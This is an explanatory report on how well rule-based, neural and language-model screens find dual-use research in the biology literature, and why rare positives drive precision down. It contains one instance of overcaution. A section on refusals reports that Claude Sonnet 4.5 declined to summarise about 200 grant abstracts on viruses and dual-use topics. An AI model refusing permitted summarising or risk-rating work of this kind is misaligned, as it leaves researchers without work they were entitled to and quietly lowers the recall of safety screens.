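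Rules often contradict each other. The simplest solution is a majority vote, but that gives a poor rule as much influence as a good one. A better method weights each vote by the rule's accuracy. Suppose three rules are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, on relevant and irrelevant papers alike, and make their errors independently. The 90% rule votes "relevant" and the other two vote "irrelevant". If the two classes are equally common, the odds that the paper is relevant are:

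(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.57

This corresponds to a probability of 72%, so the weighted method gives the opposite answer to the majority vote. But if only 5% of papers are relevant, the same votes give a probability of 12%. The method therefore needs reasonable estimates of both the base rate and the accuracies.

Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, but it is possible to estimate them from how often the rules agree. For each rule, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a is 0 for a rule no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. For each pair of rules, let c be the share of papers on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If errors are independent, c equals the product of the two rules' a values. With three rules, this gives:

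a₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃

In the example, the 90% and 70% rules would agree on 66% of papers and disagree on 34%, so c₁₂ is 0.32. The other two values are c₁₃ = 0.16 and c₂₃ = 0.08. The formula then gives a₁² = 0.64 and a₁ = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%, without anyone having to read a paper.

The calculation goes wrong when rules make the same errors. A rule that looks for "recombinant" and another that looks for "recombinant virus" will often agree because they match the same word, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy. More elaborate versions allow for overlapping rules. Schuerger and colleagues do not specify how they combined their 201 rules, so the formulas here illustrate the general approach and may not be the ones they used.

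The combined labels then served as training data for the neural network. The rules respond only to wording that the analysts thought of, but a network can learn which other words tend to appear in papers that the rules marked as relevant, and can then score a paper on which every rule abstained. However, if the rules usually mark some type of relevant research as irrelevant, the network learns to do the same.

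The team does not explain why the appendix reports weak labels on over 900,000 documents, almost six times the number of candidates. The team may have labelled papers from outside the candidate set, or the figure may count individual votes, since several rules can vote on one paper.

### What the Georgetown screen found

The experts hand-labelled two stratified samples, for which the team divided the documents into groups and sampled from each. They estimated the network's recall at 0.80 from 200 documents and its precision at 0.58 from another 1,000. The experts also labelled the same 50 documents independently, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

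A recall of 0.80 means the network missed about one relevant paper in five. If the sample came from the candidates, as seems likely, this figure excludes relevant papers that the filter had already removed. If the filter kept 90% of relevant papers, for instance, the recall of the whole screen would be 72%. The recall estimate also comes from a small sample, and the appendix gives no margin of error.

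The total of "about 7,000" papers is harder to interpret. In the methods, it is the number of publications that the classifier surfaced as likely to be relevant. In the results, it is an estimate of how many papers meet the criteria. These cannot both be right if only 58% of flagged papers are relevant:

| If 7,000 is ... | Papers flagged | Relevant papers among them | All relevant candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
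| the number flagged | 7,000 | 4,060 | 5,075 |
| the number of relevant papers among those flagged | 12,069 | 7,000 | 8,750 |
| an estimate of all relevant candidates | 9,655 | 5,600 | 7,000 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. It is unclear from the brief which row is correct, so any use of the figure as a count of flagged papers or as a base rate needs this qualification.

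Most of these positives are not dangerous either. The experts examined 488 of the papers in detail and estimated that loss-of-function results were nearly twice as common as gain-of-function results, and that 29% of papers contained both. About 58% of the 488 involved pathogens that laboratories handle at biosafety level 2, which is for agents of moderate risk, and less than 1% involved the highest level. For a reviewer looking only for dangerous gain-of-function research, the screen's precision would therefore be well below 58%, though nobody has measured how far below.

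### Dictionaries, then readers

Godbold and colleagues searched PubMed for a single phrase instead of index terms, which returned 20,347 records. Removing duplicates and abstracts of fewer than 50 words left the 20,099 already described. The researchers then compiled three dictionaries. The first contained terms from human biology and disease, such as "cancer", "embryo" and "autosomal", the second contained microbial terms, such as "virus", "fungal" and "infection", and the third contained policy terms.

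The researchers set aside, unread, 14,750 abstracts that matched the human dictionary but not the microbial one. Of the 5,346 that remained, 1,449 matched both dictionaries, 1,042 matched only the microbial one and 2,855 matched neither. Reviewers went through the titles using software that picked out organism and disease names, then read the abstracts or full papers of those that still looked relevant.

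More than half of the papers left for people to read had matched no dictionary, so a filter that required a microbial term would have discarded them. This filter removed only papers that showed some sign of being harmless, which is safer for recall than the Georgetown approach of keeping only papers with signs of relevance. But it left people with more to read, over a quarter of the original papers. That was feasible for 20,099 abstracts but would not be for all of PubMed.

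The screen could still have missed some positives. An abstract that mentioned a tumour or an embryo and named its microbe in a way the dictionary did not cover would have gone into the unread group. The researchers acknowledge that both the dictionaries and the human readers may have missed cases. The choice of phrase probably excluded more positives before either stage, since most of the gene-transfer papers the team had collected separately do not use that phrase in the title or abstract.

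### Whether the answer is 145 or 15

Reports of this study give two very different totals. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog summary, puts the number of papers that meet the federal criteria at 15, not 145. This is not an independent count, because the blogger took the number from the researchers' paper and discloses having worked with Signature Science and several of the researchers for more than 15 years.

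Both totals appear in the paper, but they come from different steps. The 145 are papers that looked dangerous after the main review. Of the 86 experimental papers among them, 47 concern resistance to antimicrobial drugs and 39 concern other aspects of virulence. On closer examination, 15 of those 39 appeared to involve dangerous gain of function under at least one of the seven criteria.

The number 15 therefore depends on leaving out all the resistance papers, although making an agent resistant to treatment is one of the seven criteria. Godbold and colleagues explain that most of this work investigated resistance in natural samples and did not transfer genetic material into another microbe. They single out five of the 47, in which researchers selected for resistance or engineered it, but do not add them to the 15. The breakdown of the 15 also changes within the paper, from seven bacterial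 papers and two on toxins in one passage to nine bacterial papers and none on toxins in the conclusion.

Reviewers would have to consider 145 of the papers further, and by the strictest estimate 15 of those are positives. Counting only the 15 lowers the precision of the original phrase search from 0.7% to 0.07%, or about one paper in 1,340. Deciding how to treat drug resistance can therefore change the measured precision more than most improvements to a classifier would.

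### Where experts disagree

Godbold and colleagues also tested how often specialists agree. They chose 22 papers on viruses that appeared to involve a gain of function and gave them to three professionals, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology. All three judged nine of the papers dangerous and six not dangerous. They disagreed on the other seven, almost a third of the set.

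The most experienced reviewer wrote an assessment of each paper first, and the other two then recorded whether they agreed, so independent ratings might have differed more. The published table appears to include one paper twice, once among the unanimous cases and once among the split ones, so the exact counts are slightly uncertain.

Taken at face value, the votes give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.57, far below the 0.85 at Georgetown, but the tasks differed. The Georgetown experts had to decide whether an experiment had changed a pathogen's function in either direction, and their sample probably included many obvious cases. The reviewers of the 22 virus papers had to decide whether the change was dangerous, and all of those papers looked like possible positives.

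Part of the disagreement came from the difference between expected and actual results. In one split case, the experiment had not produced a more harmful virus, but the lead reviewer thought its designers had expected it to. Funding rules apply before an experiment begins, so they depend on expected results, whereas a published abstract mostly reports actual ones. A screen's developers have to choose one of these standards before anyone can count its errors, and even then a classifier cannot agree with the experts more consistently than they agree with each other.

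### Preprints scored by a language model

Sharma and colleagues screened only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, without hand-written training rules or human readers. Their first stage kept any preprint that contained a string of characters from a list of dangerous agents, laboratory protocols and policy terms. They compiled the list from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls to hinder the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

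String matching kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers say this filter has high recall, but they did not measure it. They acknowledge that exact matching misses preprints that refer to a listed agent by another name or in more general terms. It can also miss work that makes an unlisted microbe dangerous. The researchers selected only the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 preprints for scoring.

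GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then rated each title and abstract on 17 criteria. Nine covered DURC, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), and five covered technical details that might make misuse easier. The researchers devised these last five and call them governance criteria. The model scored each criterion in whole numbers from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous evidence). A score of 3 required either partial direct evidence or clear contextual evidence, which is something the study's design implies but the abstract does not state.

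The researchers ran the model three times on every preprint and averaged the scores. They changed the order of the criteria each time to reduce the effect of earlier answers on later ones. They flagged the 232 preprints that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. Of these, 114 met the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Many met it on more than one kind of criterion, and 13 met it on all three.

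Flagging a paper on any one of 17 criteria favours recall, because the paper has 17 chances to reach the threshold, but it also increases false alarms. If each criterion wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, independently of the others, the screen would wrongly flag almost 16%. In practice the errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

Some of the criteria are also broader than the policy terms they are based on. One PEPP criterion is met by any research involving a pathogen capable of wide spread, so an ordinary study of a circulating virus could be flagged without meeting the US definition of a PEPP. A worked example in the prompt gives a comparison of existing strains a 3 for enhancement, on the ground that differences between them imply a potential for adaptation. The 232 flags therefore identify preprints on subjects close to dual-use concerns, not 232 cases of dangerous research.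 Sharma and colleagues use the phrase "dual-use-adjacent" and state that they do not regard the flagged preprints as dangerous.

### Controls, repeat runs and a second model

To check that the scores meant something, the team also scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the filter had rejected and 500 random papers from arXiv. It compared average scores across all 17 criteria:

| Papers | Model | Mean score (0 to 5) |
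|---|---|---|
| Random arXiv papers | Not specified | 0.001 |
| Preprints rejected by the filter | Not specified | 0.020 |
| Preprints kept by the filter | gpt-oss:120b | 0.19 |
| Preprints kept by the filter | GPT-4.1 | 1.162 |

The controls scored very low, as expected. This shows that the models can distinguish papers about dangerous agents from papers about other things, but not that they can do the harder task of distinguishing dangerous research on an agent from harmless research on the same agent. The researchers also compared the scores with random numbers between 0 and 5, but this is an easy test because the scores of any model that usually answers 0 would differ greatly from random ones.

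GPT-4.1's average score was about six times that of gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model, on preprints that had passed the same filter. A threshold of 3 evidently does not mean the same thing for both models, so a user who changed models without choosing a new threshold would get a very different number of flags. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's charts show that most of GPT-4.1's scores were 0 and few exceeded 1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.162. One possible explanation is that the prompt told the model to omit zeros from its answer, and one of the averages excluded them.

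The researchers ran each model three times and measured how consistently it scored. For GPT-4.1, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and one of those only after rounding. The two least consistent were both governance criteria. The paper labels several criteria differently in its reliability table and its appendix, so it is hard to tell which definitions worked well.

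These figures compare a model with itself, so even perfect consistency would not show that the scores are correct. Low consistency still matters for papers near the threshold. A preprint that scores 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.67 and is not flagged, but it would have been if the third score were also 3. Human experts have not checked the scores on a large scale, so the screen has no measured precision or recall.

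### How well language models screen when someone checks

Better measurements of LLM screening come from medicine, where researchers writing systematic reviews try to find every study on a question. People already screen the abstracts for these reviews, so researchers can compare an LLM's decisions with the human ones.

In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could replace a first-stage filter. They collected 6,377 PubMed records on diabetes, in which two reviewers identified 210 reports of randomised trials. A standard keyword filter kept 2,197 records and missed one trial, whose abstract used "RCT" instead of "randomised". GPT-4o-mini read every title and abstract, kept 1,080 records and missed no trials. Its precision was 19%, about twice that of the keyword filter.

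The cost was about $0.0005 per abstract, or $500 per million, so screening all 52,713 bioRxiv preprints once would have cost less than $30. Sharma and colleagues used a more expensive model, GPT-4.1, and ran it nine times on each preprint, three times for each of three prompts. Still, a cheap model could probably replace string matching as the first stage, and it would not depend on exact names.

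Other tests found somewhat lower recall. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews with 20 to 70 eligible studies each. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review. Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%, but left people with the fewest abstracts to read. With so few eligible studies, one missed study can lower recall by up to five percentage points.

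In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human decisions from a single review. On 8,277 studies, it found 91.2% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 86.4% of the others. Repeated runs gave identical results, unlike those of the bioRxiv raters. The published rates fit a set with only 34 relevant studies, of which the model found 31 while wrongly flagging about 1,120 others. If so, its precision was about 2.7%. The review's base rate of 0.4% is closer to that of dual-use screening than the 3% in the diabetes test.

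Combining models can help. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on a review that began with 42,981 records. It selected two groups of model configurations and passed a record if either group gave it enough votes. With low voting thresholds, the system found every relevant paper in the test set at 27.5% precision. Slightly stricter thresholds raised precision to 41.1% while keeping recall at 98% or more.

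The perfect recall did not hold for the full collection. After applying the system to the remaining records, Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 of the 36,816 it had rejected and found two relevant papers. At that rate, it would have missed around 150, compared with 1,819 relevant papers found, though two papers are too few for a precise estimate.

Instructions also made a large difference. Adding explicit inclusion criteria to a basic prompt improved F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, by 17%. Also asking the models to consider reasons for exclusion brought the improvement to 28.8%. Adding examples of past decisions did not help on average. The abridged prompts that Sharma and colleagues published define what counts as evidence of concern but do not list reasons to exclude a paper, such as that it only studies a natural strain. Adding such reasons might reduce false alarms with little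 effort.

When a model answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt can act as a threshold. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) compares several prompts with an increasingly strong bias towards inclusion. Stronger wording made the models include more papers, which generally raised recall and lowered precision. The effect varied between models, so a prompt tuned on one may set a different threshold on another.

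Applying any of these results to dual-use research requires caution. Tran and colleagues call finding randomised trials a relatively simple task, whereas dangerous work is seldom labelled as such and specialists disagree about what qualifies. Newer models may do better, though. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that most published tests used models that are now outdated.

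### When the model refuses to answer

LLM raters can also miss a paper by refusing to process it. Developers train models to decline requests that might help someone make a weapon, and an abstract about a dangerous pathogen can trigger a refusal even when the request is to assess the risk.

The clearest count of refusals comes from a study on a different subject, *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026). Koshiba and Ida-Kimura wanted to estimate how many Japanese grant abstracts AI had written. To prepare their data, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise 49,683 older abstracts. It declined about 200, including some on viruses and other material with possible dual-use or weapons applications.

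That is only 0.4% of the abstracts, but refusals occur most often on the subjects that a dual-use screen is looking for, and positives may be rarer than 0.4%. Suppose a collection of 50,000 papers contains 50 positives, and a model refuses 200 papers, including 20 of the positives. If the software records a refusal as a score of 0, recall cannot exceed 60%, however well the model rates the rest. If it sends all 200 to a reviewer instead, the reviewer finds the 20 positives at a precision of 10%, compared with a base rate of 0.1% in the whole collection.

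The refusal rate for screening itself is unknown, because summarising an abstract and rating its risk are different requests and other models have different safeguards. Sanghera and colleagues planned for refusals by counting a paper as included if the model still returned an error, a content-violation notice or an unreadable answer after repeated attempts. Sharma and colleagues had their software enter a 0 for any criterion missing from the model's answer. They do not report whether GPT-4.1 refused any preprints or how the software would have treated a refusal.

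Models can also give unusable answers without refusing. When Zabaleta and Lin gave models full papers instead of abstracts, some of the smaller models and those with short context limits produced a clear yes or no only about 40% of the time. The researchers added another model to convert the unclear responses into decisions. That works for a rambling answer but not for a refusal, which contains no judgement to convert.

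Refusals may also change over time. Zabaleta and Lin chose open-weight models partly because companies can change the safety systems around a hosted model in ways users can't see. A screen that depends on a hosted model could start missing papers on a particular pathogen with no change to its own code, unless its operators record refusals separately from low scores.

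## Why rarity lowers precision

Recall is measured only on positives and the false-positive rate only on harmless papers, so neither changes if a collection contains fewer positives of the same kind. Precision falls, because it depends on the proportion of positives in the collection. A screen that does well on a few hundred hand-picked abstracts can therefore be nearly useless on a whole literature, even if its recall and false-positive rate are exactly what its developers measured.

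### The formula

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A collection of N papers contains πN positives, of which the screen flags rπN. It also contains (1 − π)N harmless papers, of which the screen flags f(1 − π)N. Precision is the first of these flag counts divided by their sum, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a screen has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.28, close to what Caswell and colleagues measured for their better models. Its precision at three base rates would be:

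| Base rate | Precision | False alarms for each positive found |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 0.7% | 0.022 | 44 |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | 3,111 |

The first base rate, 25%, is plausible for a collection assembled to train a classifier. The second, 0.7%, is the share of "gain of function" papers that Godbold and colleagues presumed dangerous after their main review. The third, one paper in 10,000, is an assumed rate for a broad literature.

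At the lowest rate, a million papers include 100 positives. The screen finds 90 of them and also flags 279,972 harmless papers. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each flagged paper would need about 13 working years to check them all, and would find a positive about once every 3,100 papers.

The same relationship is easier to use in the form of odds. Before screening, the odds that a paper is a positive are π / (1 − π). A flag multiplies those odds by r / f, which here is about 3.2. This turns odds of 1 to 3 into slightly better than even, but odds of 1 to 9,999 into only about 1 to 3,111. Better recall hardly helps, since r cannot exceed 1. With perfect recall and the same false-positive rate, precision in the second case would rise only from 0.032% to 0.036%.

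To find the false-positive rate that a screen needs for a chosen precision p, solve the formula for f:

f = rπ(1 − p) / (p(1 − π))

To reach a precision of 0.5 at 90% recall, the screen can have a false-positive rate of at most 30% when a quarter of the papers are positives. This limit falls to 0.63% at a base rate of 0.7%, and to 0.009% at a base rate of 0.01%, or about 9 of every 100,000 harmless papers. If reviewers accept nine false alarms for every positive the screen finds, the last limit rises to 81 in 100,000, which is still about 350 times lower than 28%.

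### Why tests on balanced sets disappoint

Developers have a good reason to collect positives deliberately. If the base rate in a literature is 0.01%, a random sample of 272 papers has a 97% chance of containing no positives, and nobody could train or test a classifier on such a sample. But precision measured on a deliberately collected set doesn't apply to the full literature, where positives are much rarer.

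Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two sets of 20 items, one with 10 positives and the other with five. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. This shift is very mild compared with moving from a training set with 25% positives to a literature with 0.01%, which lowers the odds that an item is positive more than 3,000-fold. Saito and Rehmsmeier advise testing a finished model on data with the same mix of classes as the original population, but note that this mix is usually unknown.

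The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless papers are in the test set. If most are near misses, such as ordinary studies of dangerous pathogens, the screen will have a lower false-positive rate on a general literature, where most papers cover subjects like dentistry and heart disease. Suppose it wrongly flags 28% of harmless papers on pathogens but only 0.1% of other harmless papers, and pathogen papers make up 5% of the harmless literature. The average false-positive rate is then 1.5%. In the million-paper example, that cuts false alarms from about 280,000 to 15,000 and raises precision to 0.6%. The 28% rate may therefore be too pessimistic for a general literature, but even at 1.5%, reviewers would get about 166 false alarms for each true positive.

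A test set of easy harmless papers causes the opposite error. The classifier learns to recognise microbiology, gets an excellent false-positive rate on the test set, and then flags most of the pathogen papers it screens in use.

Small tests also can't confirm the very low false-positive rates that a screen needs when positives are rare. If a screen raises no false alarms on 200 harmless papers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of papers. By the same rule, testers would need about 33,000 harmless papers with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 9 in 100,000.

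### Adjusting scores to a new base rate

If a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities for its training set, a simple correction adapts them to a literature with fewer positives. With s for the old score, π₀ for the base rate in training and π₁ for the new one:

new odds = s / (1 − s) × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

In the earlier scoring example, the paper with features A and B scored 0.62, or odds of 1.65 to 1. If half the training papers were positive but only 1% of the literature is, the correction divides those odds by 99, which lowers the probability to 1.6%. In a classifier that adds up weights, subtracting 4.6 from the constant b has the same effect.

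Developers who gave positives extra weight in training need to correct for that too. Tripling the weight of positives acts roughly like tripling their number, so it triples the training odds in the formula.

The correction gives users a realistic estimate of how likely a flagged paper is to be a positive. It does not make the screen better at finding positives, because it doesn't change the ranking. Reviewers who read the 500 highest-scoring papers will read the same 500 with or without the correction.

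The correction also assumes that both the positives and the harmless papers in the literature resemble those in the training set. It does not apply directly to LLM ratings from 0 to 5, because these are not probabilities. For those ratings, someone has to label a sample of papers at each score and calculate what share are positives.

### What an ROC curve hides

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC mentioned earlier is the area under this curve. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds.

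The difference matters when positives are rare. The next table describes an invented classifier with an AUC of 0.96, which most developers would be pleased with:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision if 50% are positives | Precision if 0.01% are positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 93% | 85% | 0.06% |
| 2.3% | 69% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.13% | 31% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.003% | 7% | 99.95% | 17% |

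The ROC curve uses only the first two columns, so it is the same at either base rate. It climbs steeply near the left edge, which is the usual sign of a good classifier. But at a base rate of 0.01%, every threshold with a precision above 2% lies in the leftmost 0.2% of the plot, where readers cannot tell the points apart. Some researchers stretch this edge of the plot.

A precision-recall plot shows the problem clearly. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that a classifier that guesses at random has an ROC curve along the diagonal whatever the base rate, but its precision equals the base rate. The invented classifier is far more precise than guessing, which would have a precision of 0.01%, yet its precision-recall curve would lie almost flat along the bottom of the plot except at very low recall.

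A precision-recall curve is a good guide only if it uses the right base rate. A curve drawn from a balanced test set would make precision look misleadingly high, as in the third column. This can be corrected by putting each pair of recall and false-positive rate from the ROC curve into the precision formula with a realistic base rate.

Drawing a straight line between the precisions at two thresholds can overstate the precision at points between them. In the first section's example, the high threshold gave eight true positives and two false alarms (80% precision), and the middle one gave 15 true positives and 35 false alarms (30%). The midpoint of the two precisions is 55%, but the midpoint of the counts is 11.5 true positives and 18.5 false alarms, a precision of 38%.

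### Two stages in sequence

Most literature screens use more than one stage, which can work because the first stage raises the base rate for the second. Most of the papers the first stage removes are harmless, so positives are more common among those it passes on, and the second stage's base rate equals the first stage's precision.

Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The second finds 90% of the positives that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless papers that reach it. Starting from a million papers:

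| | Positives | Harmless papers | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| After the second stage | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% |

Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the overall false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Specialists could read the remaining 1,085 abstracts in about 90 hours.

Each extra stage lowers recall. If developers could chain independent screens with the rates used at the start of this section, they would need eight to reach a precision above 50% at a base rate of 0.01%. Together, these would find only 43% of the positives.

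A filter that keeps one paper in 20 can raise the base rate at most 20-fold, and it reaches that limit only if it loses no positives. The string matching that Sharma and colleagues used on bioRxiv kept 4.5% of the preprints, so it raised the base rate at most 22-fold.

Multiplying the two stages' rates gives an exact result only if the second stage's rates were measured on papers that the first stage flagged. Developers often measure both stages on the same general test set and multiply the results. This assumes that the stages make unrelated errors, but a harmless paper that one stage flags is often the kind that the next stage also flags.

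In the example, suppose instead that the second stage has a false-positive rate of 2% on the whole literature, and that the first stage also passes every harmless paper the second would flag. This could happen if the first stage is a list of pathogen names and the second is a classifier that reacts to the same names. Then 19,998 harmless papers pass both stages instead of 1,000, and precision is 0.43% instead of 7.9%. The first stage avoids running the second on 950,000 papers, but it removes none of the second stage's false alarms.

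Missing the same positives at both stages does less harm than raising the same false alarms. If the misses are shared, overall recall is higher than the product of the two stages' separate recalls, because the second stage misses only positives that the first has already missed. Overlapping false alarms are the main reason a second stage improves precision less than expected.

The bioRxiv screen may have this problem. Sharma and colleagues expected the language model to remove false matches, such as "anthrax" in a historical study, and it probably removed many. However, the model gave scores close to zero to preprints that the filter had rejected, so it would have flagged few of them even without the filter. The filter therefore probably reduced cost more than it raised precision.

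A second stage helps most when it uses information the first did not have, such as the methods section or a specialist's knowledge of the organism. Running another classifier on the same abstract takes fewer resources but is more likely to repeat the first stage's mistakes.

### How many papers journals have flagged

All these calculations need a base rate, and the longest-running evidence comes from journals. In 2003, a group of 32 mostly American editors agreed to review manuscripts for potential harm and to modify or reject those whose risks outweighed their benefits. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected what publishers and funders had found since then. The counts were very low:

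| Literature | What the count covers | Count | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals, after 2003 | Manuscripts sent for additional biosecurity review | 3 of 16,000 | 19 |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | Biology submissions identified as having dual-use potential | 28 of 74,000 | 38 |
| Nine ASM journals, reported in 2017 | Manuscripts mentioning agents on the DURC list | 0.04% a year | 40 |

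The Nature journals rejected none of their 28 for this reason. The third row comes from a message to the National Academies by an ASM official, who also said that ASM's journals rejected 0% of manuscripts solely over dual-use concerns. The figure in that row is surprisingly low for journals that specialise in microbes, given that the list included several well-studied pathogens. It may count only manuscripts that the journals' screening flagged.

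The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the most thorough review systems. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), ASM's 16 journals automatically screen every manuscript for words and agents of concern, and people also assess manuscripts against a set of questions. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. By 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some alongside an editorial.

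Most journals have looked less carefully. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals by Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12 journals) had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" when handling manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use. The survey counted journals rather than manuscripts, so it doesn't show what share of manuscripts were flagged, and journals interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* also found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies.

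Funders also found few cases. Rappert reports that the Wellcome Trust, a large British charity that funds medical research, identified three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014. It declined the last two on scientific merit. Over the same years, the US government increased biodefence research funding by billions of dollars, which should have produced more work of this kind.

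### Why a flag count is not a base rate

A flag count combines the positives that reviewers noticed with the harmless papers that they wrongly suspected. If q is the share of papers flagged, then q = rπ + f(1 − π), and so:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

The base rate therefore depends on r and f, and nobody has measured either for journal editors. The Nature journals flagged 0.038% of submissions. If every flag was correct but editors recognised only one in 10 positives, the true base rate was 0.38%. If most of the flags were mistaken and editors missed few positives, the true rate was below 0.038%.

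Recall may be low because review often begins with an author or editor who must first recognise the problem. Rappert notes that many scientific bodies considered researchers largely unaware of how others might misuse their work. He also describes how the low counts influenced later rules. By 2007, partly because of these counts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity expected few cases, and it concluded that researchers could make the initial assessment of their own projects without spending much time on it. If researchers were missing cases, this arrangement would keep the counts low.

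Rejections are an even worse guide, because an editor can consider a paper dangerous and still publish it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) reports that editors had almost always chosen full publication, often asking for more detail on safety measures. Under US policy, fundamental research was either classified or open, which left little legal room to publish only part of a result. Authors could also post the work on a preprint server without a journal's approval.

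With software, the uncertainty is usually in the other direction, because false alarms can make up most of the flags. Sharma and colleagues' language model flagged 23.2% of the preprints it scored. If its recall was 90% and its false-positive rate was 5%, about 21% of the scored preprints were positives. If the false-positive rate was 20%, only 4.6% were positives, and if it was 23.2%, false alarms alone could account for all the flags. Without a large human check, the published results are consistent with all three cases.

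### How the definition moves the base rate

The bioRxiv scores also suggest how much the share of preprints flagged depends on the definition. If the 1,000 scored preprints were typical of all those that passed the filter, the screen would flag about 1.0% of bioRxiv preprints on at least one of its 17 criteria, 0.5% on at least one DURC criterion, and 0.06% on all three kinds of criteria at once. These rates span an 18-fold range even though they come from the same set of scores, and they include flags that have not yet been checked for correctness.

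Human judgments vary in a similar way. The strictest count by Godbold and colleagues is about a tenth of their initial count. In their test with 22 virus papers, 41% counted as dangerous when all three specialists had to agree, and 73% when one specialist's judgment was enough.

Imperiale and Casadevall, who served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for nine years, consider its definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) useful for excluding fields such as cancer research but hard to apply to the papers that remain. They think most scientists, reviewers and editors are not equipped to assess what risks one can "reasonably anticipate", as the definition requires. That assessment can also change after publication. In 2013, a journal published a paper without some of its data because existing treatments appeared not to work against what it described, but later work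 showed that they did.

A narrower definition of a positive lowers precision even if the screen stays the same. Suppose a collection of 10,000 papers contains 100 positives under a broad definition, and a screen flags 90 of them along with 99 harmless papers. Its precision is 48%. Under a stricter definition, only 10 of the 100 count as positives, and the screen flagged nine of them. Its recall is still 90%, but the other 81 positives it flagged under the broad definition are now false alarms, so its precision falls to 4.8%.

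## Measuring recall when almost every paper is harmless

The precision formula takes recall as an input, but recall is much harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, reviewers read a random sample of flagged papers and count the positives. Flagged papers are few and easy to get, and they usually include a fair number of positives. Schuerger and colleagues estimated a precision of 0.58 from 1,000 documents. If all 1,000 were flagged papers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.61. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

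Estimating recall also requires the number of positives the screen missed, which are among the unflagged papers, where positives are even rarer than in the literature as a whole. The most direct approach is to have people label a random sample of the whole literature and check how many of the positives the screen flagged. On average, the number of papers they need to read is the number of positives wanted divided by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, finding 50 positives takes 5,000 papers, or about 420 hours at five minutes each. At 0.01%, it takes 500,000 papers, or about 23 working years.

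### What a few dozen positives can show

Suppose a random sample contains 40 positives and the screen flagged 32 of them. The estimated recall is 0.80, but another sample could easily have given 0.70 or 0.88. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed recall, n for the number of positives in the sample, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

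(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 32 out of 40, this gives about 0.65 to 0.90. The screen may miss one dangerous paper in 10 or more than one in three. The interval narrows slowly as the number of positives grows:

| Positives in the sample | Flagged | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
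| 400 | 320 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

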